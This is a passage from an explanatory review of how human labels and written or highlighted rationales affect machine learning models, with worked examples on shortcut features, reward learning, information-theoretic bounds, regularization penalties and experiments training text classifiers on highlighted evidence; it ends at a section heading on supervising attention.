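# How human labels and reasons change AI models and joint human-AI decisions

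## The forms of human input, from labels to written reasons

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common form, people supply the examples along with the right answers, called labels, such as "this email is spam", "this scan shows a tumour" or "this reply is better than that one". People can also mark the words that led them to a label, correct a model that used the wrong evidence, or write a sentence of justification. Any reason a person gives for a label, in whatever form, is called a rationale.

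Researchers collect rationales for two purposes. They hope to improve the model, so that it makes fewer mistakes, still works when conditions change, or gives explanations that people recognise. They also hope to improve decisions in hiring, medicine and content moderation, where a person often makes the final decision while looking at the model's output. Reasons take longer to give than labels, so researchers need to test whether rationales achieve either purpose.

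### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a university department wants help sorting applications for academic jobs. An expert reads past CVs and labels each one "good fit" or "poor fit". The model receives each CV as a list of features, which are recorded properties such as whether the applicant has a PhD and how many publications the CV lists. The model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers to turn these features into a prediction. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

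The measure of closeness is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction departs from the label. In the standard formulation, which Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) set out in *AI, Meet Human*, training looks for the function f with the lowest average loss over n labelled examples:

average loss = (1/n) × [ L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ]

Here x₁ is the first CV, y₁ is the expert's label for it, and L is the loss on that CV. A loss of one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer changes in jumps and is very hard to minimise, so developers use a smoother function. A common one is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the expert's label. If the model gives "good fit" a probability of 0.6 for a CV that the expert approved, the loss is 0.51. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training repeats small adjustments of this kind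 across all the examples.

The formula does not include the expert's reasons. Suppose that every approved CV lists a PhD, many publications and a university email address. A model that relies on the email address can reach the same loss as one that relies on the PhD and the publications, so the labels don't distinguish between them. But the model that relies on the email address can wrongly reject a strong candidate who applies from a private account. The email address is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once conditions change. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe an image classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow behind it, as there is in many of the wolf pictures in the training set.

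A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, as Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Labels*. Such a choice leaves out more when the answers are long. Chatbot developers often collect labels of the form "response A is better", which don't show which part of the response earned the verdict. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes this as a credit assignment problem. Even "neutral" is ambiguous, since it may mean that the two responses were equally good on every count or that one was kinder and the other more accurate.

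### What else people can provide

AI systems now routinely explain themselves to users. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if users explained themselves to the systems. Their workshop paper catalogues forms of input and sketches ways to use them, but reports no experiments.

Several familiar forms in the catalogue contain no reasons. One is example data, as in Query-by-Browsing, a database tool that infers a query from the rows a user ticks as wanted or crosses out as unwanted. Others include labels, star ratings (which Dix and colleagues treat as labels given after the fact), and implicit signals such as clicks, purchases and sensor readings.

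In other forms of input, the user responds to something the model has produced. If the model consists of readable rules, the user can reject a rule or change a threshold in it. If the model is opaque but comes with an explanation, the user can accept the explanation, reject it but agree with the answer, or edit it, as the FRANK system allows.

The remaining forms are reasons that come from the person: constraints on which features to use, weights for their importance, intermediate concepts, and free text. Dix and colleagues illustrate a constraint with an imagined expert who labels a CV a good fit for an academic job because "has_PhD is Yes and number_of_publications is large". The table uses the same expert to illustrate all the forms, and its other entries are invented to match.

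| Form of input | What the expert gives | What the record holds | Cost to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example data | Picks this CV out of a pile | One wanted example | Searching the pile |
| Label | "Good fit" | The answer | Reading the CV |
| Rating | Four stars for the model's suggestion | The answer, with a degree | Reading the CV, choosing a point on a scale |
| Implicit signal | Two minutes on the publications page | Behaviour that needs interpretation | None |
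| Edit to a rule | "More than 5 publications" becomes "more than 15" | A threshold for every CV | Foreseeing the effect on other cases |
| Edit to an explanation | Strikes out "university email address" | Evidence to ignore | Reading the explanation as well as the CV |
| Feature constraint | "has_PhD is Yes and number_of_publications is large" | Features that the decision must use | Naming the features |
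| Importance weights | PhD 0.8, publications 0.6, teaching 0.2 | The relative pull of each feature | Putting numbers on a judgement |
| Intermediate concept | "Independent researcher" | A concept between the raw CV and the verdict | Applying the concept consistently |
| Free text | "The papers since the PhD open a new topic" | Grounds that no existing feature covers | Composing a sentence |

Feature constraints vary in strictness. The expert may give an exact condition (more than 15 publications), give a direction (the number is large), or say only that publications must play a part. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, Dix and colleagues suggest forcing the tests on PhD and publications into the path that this CV follows. For importance weights in a neural network, they propose making larger adjustments to the connections from features the expert rated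 highly. One internal unit of the network could represent an intermediate concept. Where the expert has supplied the concept's value, training sets the unit to that value and treats any difference between the two as an additional error to reduce. Free text is the most expressive form but the hardest to use, because a person or another language model must first convert it into something that training can act on.

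Research on text has its own names for rationales. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, sorts them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations, which are sentences that must follow a prescribed form. In one of its examples, the task is to decide whether "a white race dog runs around his yard" can be true of a dog that runs on a track. A highlight marks the key words in the two sentences. The written reason, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", supplies knowledge that neither sentence contains.

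A highlight shows where the evidence is but not how it leads to the label, so *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) does not count highlights as explanations in the psychological sense. The paper distinguishes between evidence, mechanism and procedure. In the CV example, the highlighted line with the PhD is evidence, "the post involves supervising doctoral students, so the holder needs a doctorate" is a mechanism, and "shortlist anyone with a PhD and more than 15 papers" is a procedure. A person who labels reliably may still struggle to give the mechanism, just as most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why.

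### What reasons cost

*ER-Test* (2022) measured how long crowd workers took to annotate 200 short film reviews. They took 141 seconds per review to give a label, 110 seconds to highlight the supporting words when they already had the label, and 263 seconds to do both. At those rates, workers could label about 187 reviews in the time they would need to label and highlight 100. An experiment that compares the same examples with and without rationales doesn't account for this difference in annotation time.

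Annotation takes more time and money when documents are longer and experts are scarcer. Annotators for the *ERASER* (2019) benchmark took about 5 minutes to mark all the evidence in a full-length film review, rather than just enough to support the label. Professionals took 31 minutes to do the same for a medical article, at a cost of 13 dollars.

Richer input can reduce the total time annotators spend. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people who judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds, picking out and labelling the most extreme of four took 6.5, and ranking all four took 17.3. In tests with simulated annotators, a classifier needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. At those speeds, labelling would take roughly 95 minutes, selecting 51 and ranking 55. Ranking conveys the most information per question, but selecting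 would take slightly less time overall because each question is quicker to answer.

Implicit signals, such as logs of what a person opens and for how long, require no extra effort from that person. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested them in *PERSONAJUDGE*, with 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers logged each annotator's activity in the interface, then had the annotators explain their reasoning aloud over a replay of the session. They put some of a person's past judgements into a language model's prompt and had the model predict that person's verdict on new pairs, with three possible answers. With judgements alone, average accuracy was 48.9% on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding the interface logs lowered it to 45.7% and 49.2%. Adding the spoken reasons raised it to 50.5% and 53.7%, but collecting them took roughly five times more time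 per item. These gains are small, and they come from adding examples to the prompts of models from 2024 and 2025, without training. He, Qi and colleagues also caution that they supplied the logs as raw events, and that summaries such as total reading time might work better.

### This case or every case

Dix and colleagues use a hiring example to show that everyday reasons are usually local, meaning they hold for this case and others like it. A global reason is a rule for all cases. A panel member might say one candidate got the job because of "a PhD and a high publication rate", then explain another's success by industrial experience and large grants. A developer who treats the first reason as a global rule will train a model that rejects the second candidate.

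Local and global reasons can take the same form. In Query-by-Browsing, a user who selects the salary column for the whole table gives a global reason, and one who selects the salary cell in a single row gives a local one. In text classification, a highlight on one review is local, whereas a list of words that count as positive wherever they appear is global. *ER-Test* compares local and global reasons, which it calls instance-level and task-level rationales. The word list takes far less work, since nobody has to annotate each review, but it ignores context. Editing a rule also saves work, according to Teso and colleagues, because one change affects many cases. But rules from different experts can conflict, and someone then has to decide which one takes precedence.

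### When input enters

People can give input before training, while interacting with a model, or at the moment of a decision. Before training, the department's expert labels each CV in a stack of old ones and perhaps adds a highlight. Most datasets of rationales are made this way. The expert has to guess which reasons will be useful, because there is no model yet whose mistakes could guide the work.

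During interaction, the model produces a verdict and an explanation for a CV, the expert corrects either or both, and the developers update the model before the next round. This lets the expert focus on errors the model actually makes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework that draws on 141 papers, distinguishes reactive feedback, which answers a query from the system, from proactive feedback, which the person volunteers. The choice affects what feedback the developers receive, because a system that selects its own queries may never show anyone the email-address problem.

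After training, the model scores each new application, and an expert accepts or overrides the score. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight, and contrast it with systems that route each case to either the person or the machine. An override changes the outcome for one applicant, but it changes the model only if someone stores the correction and later trains on it. A study of overrides can therefore find better decisions without any improvement in the model.

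### Judging explanations and joint decisions

An AI explanation is a reason that a system shows a person for its own output. Human rationales are often used to train systems to produce these explanations and to grade the results, so it is important to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely a model's explanation matches the evidence people marked. An explanation that highlights the PhD and the publication list is plausible because the expert chose the same lines. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the output depends on. If changing the email address flips the verdict, an explanation that names the address is faithful.

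Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people, but overlap with human highlights is a common way to measure it. They warn that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and vice versa. A developer can train a separate text generator on human-written reasons and attach it to a model, and its explanations will read well whatever the model bases its output on. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the plausible but unfaithful explanation beside it for the real basis of the prediction. A rise in plausibility after training on human rationales is therefore weak evidence that the model now uses the right features.

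Neither quality guarantees that an explanation helps anyone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists a third dimension, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

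The direct test of usefulness is joint performance, the accuracy of the decisions a person and an AI make together. Suppose an expert alone judges 75 of 100 CVs correctly and the model alone judges 80 correctly. If together they get 78 right, the expert has gained from the model, but following the model every time would have been more accurate. Complementary performance means doing better together than either does alone, which in this example requires at least 81 correct judgments. A frequent obstacle is overreliance, where the person accepts the model's output when it is wrong.

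Human input can change a model's accuracy, robustness or explanations without improving joint performance, so the two effects need separate evidence. For example, a model that improves only on CVs the expert already judged correctly may add nothing to the pair's decisions. Human input might also improve joint performance without changing the model, if having to write down a reason before seeing the score helps the expert decide better.

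## What theory says a reason adds to a label

### Two features that always agree

Suppose developers want a robot arm to pick up boxes large enough to store toys. A person watches pairs of attempts and labels the better one. In every pair, the robot lifts a large red box in one attempt and a small blue box in the other, and the person always chooses the attempt with the large red box. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* to show how labels can mislead training. Colour is a shortcut here, like the university email address on the CVs, because it agrees with size in every comparison.

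In this example, the labels train a reward model, which scores attempts so that the robot can learn to make high-scoring ones. The score is a × size + b × colour, where size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and colour is 1 for red and 0 for blue. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is standard for comparisons, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of the chosen attempt minus the score of the other. In training, d equals a + b for every pair, so only this sum affects the loss. The table compares three models whose weights sum to 3, on the training pairs and on swapped pairs, in which the large box is blue and the small one is red.

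| Model | a (size) | b (colour) | Loss per training pair | Loss per swapped pair | Errors in 100 test pairs, 60 of them swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Colour only | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 60 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 | about 30, by coin toss |

A thousand more training pairs of the same kind would leave the three models tied. But if the person adds "because it picks up the large box", that one sentence would break the tie, because only the size model relies on the stated feature.

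Large datasets can have the same problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that were trained on 52,326 comparisons and had access to every feature behind the preferences. The models had high test accuracy, but they consistently scored the poor behaviour of systems trained with them above the behaviour of a system trained on the true reward.

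Hwang and colleagues use the sentence itself in training. A language model converts it into a direction in the space where the reward model represents attempts. Training then pushes the reward model to account for the preference through the part of its score along that direction rather than the rest. When conditions changed, such as when the researchers swapped the colours, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines.

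### Information about a single preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, use information theory to measure what a rationale adds when the label is a preference between two chatbot responses. They write S for the query and its two responses, Z for the preference and R for the rationale. Their measure is

I(Z;R|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|R,S)

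H is entropy, the uncertainty about an answer, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The formula starts with the uncertainty about the preference after reading the query and responses, and subtracts the uncertainty left after also reading the rationale.

To calculate it, Just and colleagues reduce each rationale to the response it supports. They then distinguish three regimes by how often the person preferred that response. The table applies their formula to a hard comparison, in which S leaves the preference at 50–50, and an easier one, in which S gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred.

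| Regime | How often the rationale supports the preferred response | Bits added, hard comparison | Bits added, easier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately informative | 75% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Moderately informative | 90% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Maximally informative | 100% | 1 | 0.47 |

A rationale can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so it adds little when the preferred response is obvious. Just and colleagues conclude that rationales are most useful when a predictor that sees only S is overconfident. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because it depends only on the true probability of the preference. If people prefer response A 30% of the time, a maximally informative rationale adds 0.88 bits whether the predictor estimated 30% or 10%.

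In the robot example, I(Z;R|S) is zero. The person always chooses the larger box, so anyone who knows this rule and sees the pair already knows the preference. Yet the reason was what separated the size model from the colour model. I(Z;R|S) measures how much a reason helps with one answer, not how much it helps in finding the rule behind all of them.

Just and colleagues address learning in a second result. It concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new cases from the same source. They derive an upper limit for each kind of training:

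with rationales: gap ≤ √[(2σ²/n) × (I(θ;Z) + δ + η₁)]

without rationales: gap ≤ √[(2σ²/n) × (I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z))]

Here n is the number of examples, σ reflects how widely the loss varies, and θ stands for the trained model's adjustable numbers. I(θ;Z) is what those numbers retain about the labels, which should be similar in both cases. I(θ;S|Z) is what they retain about the queries and responses beyond the labels, including accidental detail. The limit with rationales replaces this term with two small quantities, and it holds under these conditions:

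- The rationale contains little beyond the preference: H(R|Z) ≤ η₁.
- The rationale nearly reveals the preference: H(Z|R) ≤ η₂.
- Given the labels and rationales, the model retains little else from the queries and responses: I(θ;S|Z,R) ≤ δ.

Rationales lower the limit when δ + η₁ is smaller than I(θ;S|Z). For example, if I(θ;Z) is 2 in both cases and the remaining terms add up to 2 with rationales and 6 without, the totals are 4 and 8, so training with rationales reaches the same limit with half as many examples.

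This argument depends mostly on its conditions. A rationale that only repeats the label, such as "response A is better", satisfies the first two perfectly, with η₁ and η₂ both zero. A specific reason such as "A is shorter and answers the question" raises η₁, as if the detail were noise. Just and colleagues call their justification of the third condition partial, since a full one would depend on the training algorithm.

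The result also assumes that the model receives a rationale when it predicts, although new cases normally arrive without one. The training method the paper later tests has the model generate the rationale instead. Lowering the limit on the gap also doesn't guarantee a lower error. The colour model has no gap on new pairs from the same source, because it is right about all of them.

### Ruling out rival models

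In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) come closer to the robot example by studying how quickly training examples eliminate wrong models. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written steps between a question and its answer, but the mathematics applies to any extra output recorded alongside the label. Each candidate model produces both an answer and a reason, and it is eliminated unless both match the training data on every example.

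Consider all the candidates that answer more than a share ε of cases wrongly. Among them, find the one that is hardest to catch, meaning the one that matches the true model's answer and reason together on the largest share of cases, q. The CoT information I is −ln q. Altabaa and colleagues prove that the following number of examples is enough to eliminate every such candidate, except with a small chance of failure:

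examples needed = [ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/chance of failure)] / I

With labels alone, ε takes the place of I, and about 200 examples are needed for 1,000 candidates, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure. If every candidate that gets more than 5% of answers wrong would get the answer or the reason wrong on at least 40% of cases, then I is 0.51 and 20 examples with reasons are enough.

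One example with a reason is worth I/ε plain labels, or about ten here. Developers can compare this ratio with the extra annotation time. At the speeds measured in *ER-Test*, highlights would save time only if the ratio exceeded 1.9. Developers can also mix the two kinds of data. By a related formula in the paper, ten examples with reasons and about a hundred plain labels would give the same guarantee as the 20 examples with reasons.

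Another version of the theory covers cases where the training and test data differ. In the robot example, the colour model matches every training label, so q is 1 and labels alone provide no information, however many there are. When each label comes with a reason, the colour model would give "red" where the person gives "large". It then matches no cases, so I is infinite and a single example eliminates it.

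This benefit depends on a link between a model's reasons and its answers. If a model can output "large" as its reason and still choose by colour, checking its reasons reveals nothing about its choices. Altabaa and colleagues confirm that reasons bring no statistical advantage when the candidate models can pair any reasons with any answers. Training a model to produce plausible explanations, without making them faithful, would therefore lose the benefit.

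The theory also assumes that some candidate can reproduce both the labels and the reasons. When that holds, I is never smaller than ε, so reasons cannot increase the number of examples needed. Reasons can make training less effective if the assumption is false. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which one candidate gets every answer right but no candidate can reproduce any of the reasons. All candidates then score equally badly on answers and reasons combined, so training on the labels alone would work better. Something similar could happen if experts cite facts that the model's input doesn't contain.

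The benefit of richer feedback also depends on what data the learner already has. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a hidden solution by trial and error. For a solution of five steps with ten options at each, its measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if feedback reveals only whether the whole attempt is correct. The measure falls to about 50 if feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to about 5 if it also corrects that step. The guarantees require unbiased feedback that the learner can interpret, and random text makes the difficulty infinite.

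*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), however, proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgements of each step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes good coverage, which roughly means that the data already include the situations that matter, whereas the learner in Xu and colleagues' example begins with no data.

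The robot data lack coverage too. One labelled pair with a large blue box and a small red one would rule out the colour model, even if no reason were given. A reason is therefore most valuable where such examples are missing, hard to produce, or hard to think of because nobody has noticed the shortcut.

### When people name only some of the causes

In the robot example the person named the one feature that mattered, but usually people can name only some of what matters. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo analyse this situation in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (2025). They illustrate it with sorting pictures of birds into seabirds and landbirds, though they did not train a model on this task. People name some causes of the label, such as features of the wings and beak, and another model extracts further features from the picture. Some of these further features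 are real causes that nobody named, and others are shortcuts, such as the colour of the background. The developers can't tell which are which.

A common remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the weights the model places on features. The simplest are the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty, which adds up their squares. Hong and colleagues apply these penalties equally to all the extracted features but not to the named causes. The analysis assumes that the named and unnamed causes together include every cause of the outcome, and that each contributes in proportion to its weight.

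Their Proposition 1 shows that an L1 penalty, or a related penalty called EYE that favours features named by experts, does not guarantee less reliance on shortcuts. It also shows that an L2 penalty, or a variant that weights each feature's penalty by its estimated causal role, never increases the weight on a shortcut.

For L1, Hong and colleagues consider a shortcut that is an exact copy of an unnamed cause in the training data. Suppose the two features' weights must add up to 2 to fit the labels. A model without a penalty might give each feature a weight of 1. Hong and colleagues argue that L1 moves all the weight onto one feature, which may be the shortcut. Strictly, the L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, since 1 + 1 = 2 + 0. Their point still holds, because a model can keep the shortcut and drop the real cause, and no other model that fits the labels has a lower penalty.

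L1 can even favour the shortcut. If two unnamed causes each need a weight of 1, and a single shortcut equals their sum, using the shortcut instead cuts the penalty from 2 to 1. Hong and colleagues saw this in simulations, where L1 put all the weight on a shortcut that carried similar information to two unnamed causes.

An L2 penalty is smallest when identical features share the weight equally, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². It also shrinks both weights. At a moderate strength (0.5 for features with a variance of 1), each falls from 1 to 0.8. The model then relies less on both the shortcut and the real cause, and its predictions become too small. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights and predictions further, because it treats the two features the same way.

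The guarantee for L2 seems too strong when the features aren't exact copies. For example, a real cause might have a true weight of 2, and a shortcut might have a correlation of 0.9 with it but no effect of its own. With plenty of data, a model without a penalty finds the right weights, 2 and 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes them to 1.45 and 0.45, so the model relies more on the shortcut. The proof shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of the weights, but that doesn't mean each weight shrinks. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, L2 also increased reliance on a shortcut that correlated with unnamed causes, a result they call unexpected.

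When the shortcut correlated only with named causes, every penalty Hong and colleagues tried worked in the linear model. The named causes held all the information in the shortcut and carried little or no penalty, so the model could move its weight onto them. A list of some causes therefore protects much better against shortcuts that stand in for those causes than against shortcuts that stand in for the rest. When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network, the penalties failed even for shortcuts that correlated only with named causes.

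One method, a penalty that grows as a feature's estimated causal effect approaches zero, succeeded in all three linear simulations. But the researchers had set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, which in effect identified the shortcut in advance. In practice, a person could provide that information by looking at the evidence the model uses and marking the background colour as irrelevant. Developers can apply this correction to neural networks through a gradient penalty.

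### What experiments should find

If these analyses are right, reasons should improve accuracy most when labels are few. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats a reason as a restriction on the models that training may choose, such as a rule that the background must have little influence. With fewer models to choose from, training is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. For a linear model with many features, a rule that fixes the direction of the weights to within about 6 degrees cuts the allowance for error from such patterns to roughly a tenth of what it would be without the rule.

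That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the benefit fades as labels accumulate. But a restriction that excludes the best model adds the same error however many labels there are. Suppose reasons remove 10 percentage points of error at 100 labels, and therefore 1 point at 10,000, while a flaw in them adds 2 points at both sizes. The reasons would then reduce error by 8 points with 100 labels and increase it by 1 point with 10,000. In simulations with correct constraints, Pukdee and colleagues found that the constraints helped mainly when labels were scarce.

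The choice of test data should matter just as much. On new pairs in which the large box is always red, the size and colour models are both perfect, so the reason would appear to add nothing. If 60 of every 100 pairs are swapped, the same reason raises accuracy by 60 percentage points. Experiments on ordinary test sets should therefore find smaller gains than experiments that deliberately break a misleading correlation.

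Reasons should also help more when they are complete. A highlight may mark a typical phrase but omit the context that makes it decisive, so a model that learns to use only the marked words loses information it needs. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that human rationales vary in whether they give a model enough information to predict the label. They also found that matching people's highlights most closely doesn't always produce the most accurate model.

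Finally, errors in the reasons should reduce the gains, especially when the same error recurs. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, study a learner that justifies each prediction with an earlier example. When the prediction is wrong, a teacher supplies the right label and a feature that separates the two cases, such as stripes to tell a zebra from a horse. With a perfect teacher whose concept consists of five groups, their method makes at most 30 mistakes, no matter how many features there are. If the teacher's feedback can be misleading on five cases, the limit rises to 150 when no wrong feature recurs against the same earlier example, and to 310 when all five cases can point to the same wrong feature. These are worst-case limits, but they suggest that errors from a misconception shared by all annotators would do more damage than the same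 number of unrelated errors.

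## Training classifiers with highlighted evidence

The most direct test of what highlights add is to train the same classifier twice on the same labelled texts, once with the highlights and once without. Both versions then classify new texts that nobody has highlighted. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2007, on film reviews, reading comprehension, hate speech and medical records. Training on highlights usually makes a model's explanations much more like people's. In most studies it raises accuracy by a few points at most, and often not at all. Its effects on faithfulness and on fairness between groups are small or inconsistent.

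### Deleting the evidence from a review

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers went through 1,800 of the reviews and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, such as "the romance was enchanting". The average review had between eight and nine highlights. The remaining 200 reviews served as the test set.

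The classifier was a support vector machine, then a popular method for sorting text. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words that a review contains. A total above zero means "positive" and a total below zero means "negative". Write x for the words in the review, w for the weights, w·x for the total, and y for the label, which is +1 or −1. Training looks for small weights that satisfy this constraint for each review:

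y(w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ

The total should fall on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The slack ξ is how far a review falls short of that margin, and training keeps the slack low by adding it to the loss.

To make use of a highlight, Zaidan and colleagues deleted it from the review. They called the shortened review, v, a contrast example. A review without "the romance was enchanting" may still be positive, but the classifier should be less sure of it. They therefore added a second constraint for each highlight, with its own slack:

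y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here μ sets how far the total should drop when the highlighted words are deleted. Suppose a positive review has a total of 1.2. This satisfies the first constraint, so fitting the label requires no change to the weights. If μ is 0.5 and deleting the highlighted words lowers the total only to 1.1, the drop is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the slack is 0.8. Training can reduce this slack by giving more weight to "romance" and "enchanting". Training also penalizes large weights, so it can then take some weight away from words that just happened to occur in positive reviews, such as an actor's name.

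With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. That is about a third fewer errors, but only about seven reviews in a test set of 200. Highlighting half of the training reviews gave most of the gain, raising accuracy to 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also found that the rest of the text mattered. Ordinary classifiers trained on reviews with the highlights cut out, or on the highlights alone, did worse than one trained on full reviews, and the one trained on the highlights alone did worst.

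Of the four annotators the researchers timed, three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long as 1,600 plain labels. Training on the 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and training on the 1,600 plain labels gave 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two test reviews. For a typical annotator, then, highlights and extra labels were about equally good uses of time. The fourth annotator could have labelled and highlighted only about 360 reviews in the time 1,600 plain labels would take, so extra labels would probably have been a better use of that annotator's time.

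Deleting evidence is harder in a picture, because no pixel value is neutral in the way that a missing word is. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast examples with a statistical model of how a person chooses highlights. Training then looks for the word weights that maximise

P(labels | texts, word weights) × P(highlights | texts, labels, word weights, annotator's habits)

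If an annotator often highlights "gripping" in positive reviews, those highlights are more probable when "gripping" has a large positive weight, so training raises the weight. The method also models the annotator's habits, such as how long the highlights tend to be and whether they stop at punctuation, so training doesn't have to treat every highlighted word as important. With 100 training reviews, the method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for each of four annotators. It was also more accurate than training with contrast examples at most of the larger training sizes.

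However, Zaidan and Eisner had to limit the influence of the highlights. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each of which the annotator either highlighted or left alone. When both parts of the formula had full weight, the model predicted the highlights better but the labels noticeably worse. They solved this by reducing the weight of the highlights to between 1/50 and 1/300.

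### Why matching the highlights is a poor target

Neural networks later replaced support vector machines for most text classification, and accuracy gains from highlights became harder to find. Carton and colleagues investigated why, using two networks trained together. An extractor selects words from the text, and a predictor gives an answer from those words alone. They trained the extractor to match human highlights, with a loss that grows for each word it wrongly selects or leaves out.

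On MultiRC, a reading test in which the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true, this training reached 67.0% accuracy. That was slightly below the 68.1% for BERT, a widely used language model that read the full passage without highlights. The highlights did contain useful information, because the ordinary BERT model's accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers showed it only the words that people had highlighted.

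Carton and colleagues then deliberately damaged the highlights to see which errors mattered. BERT did better with the highlights than with the whole passage until about 40% of the highlighted words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Extra words are usually just clutter, but the answer may depend on a single missing word. The standard loss penalizes both errors equally, so an extractor can match the highlights fairly well and still omit the word that the predictor needs. In this experiment the extractor found only 53% of the highlighted words.

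The highlights also varied in quality. About a quarter of them led BERT to the wrong answer when they were its only input. BERT would have answered 27% of those cases correctly with the full passage, so a model that learned to rely on such highlights would get some cases wrong that it could otherwise get right.

The best version for MultiRC penalised a missed word five times as heavily as an extra one, selected whole sentences, and marked unselected words as less important instead of hiding them. With this version, the extractor found 78% of the highlighted words, and accuracy rose to 71.2%, about three points above BERT. The best versions for two other datasets gained less. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER, which tests fact-checking, and from 89.7% to 90.1% on E-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The E-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. All these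 figures may be somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many variants: 72 for MultiRC and FEVER, and 36 for E-SNLI.

Carton and colleagues also tried ignoring the highlights that misled BERT, but this either made no difference or reduced accuracy. Marking words instead of hiding them did improve accuracy. However, it also lets the predictor see the whole passage, so it is less certain that the words the extractor selected explain the predictor's answer.

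### Explanations that people prefer

Highlights have a clearer effect on how people rate a model's explanations. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used the same film reviews to train two versions of a neural network that gives each sentence a weight and classifies the review from the weighted sentences. One version learned the weights from the labels alone. The other learned from the highlights and weighted each sentence by the estimated probability that a person would highlight it. The second version was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

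Each version's explanation was the three sentences it weighted most heavily. For the 166 reviews that both versions classified correctly, crowd workers saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one that better supported the verdict. They preferred the explanation from the version trained on highlights in 43% of cases and the other in 20%, and judged the two equal in 36%. In the examples Strout and colleagues print, the version trained without highlights tends to pick sentences about the plot, while the version trained on them picks sentences that give the reviewer's opinion.

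The workers judged how well the sentences supported the verdict, not whether the network had relied on them, so their preference is evidence of plausibility. Among the reviews that both versions misclassified, the version trained on highlights tended to select sentences that supported its mistake, while the other version selected more sentences that pointed to the correct answer. Strout and colleagues consider this analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, training on highlights could increase overreliance by making wrong answers look well supported.

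### Supervising attention

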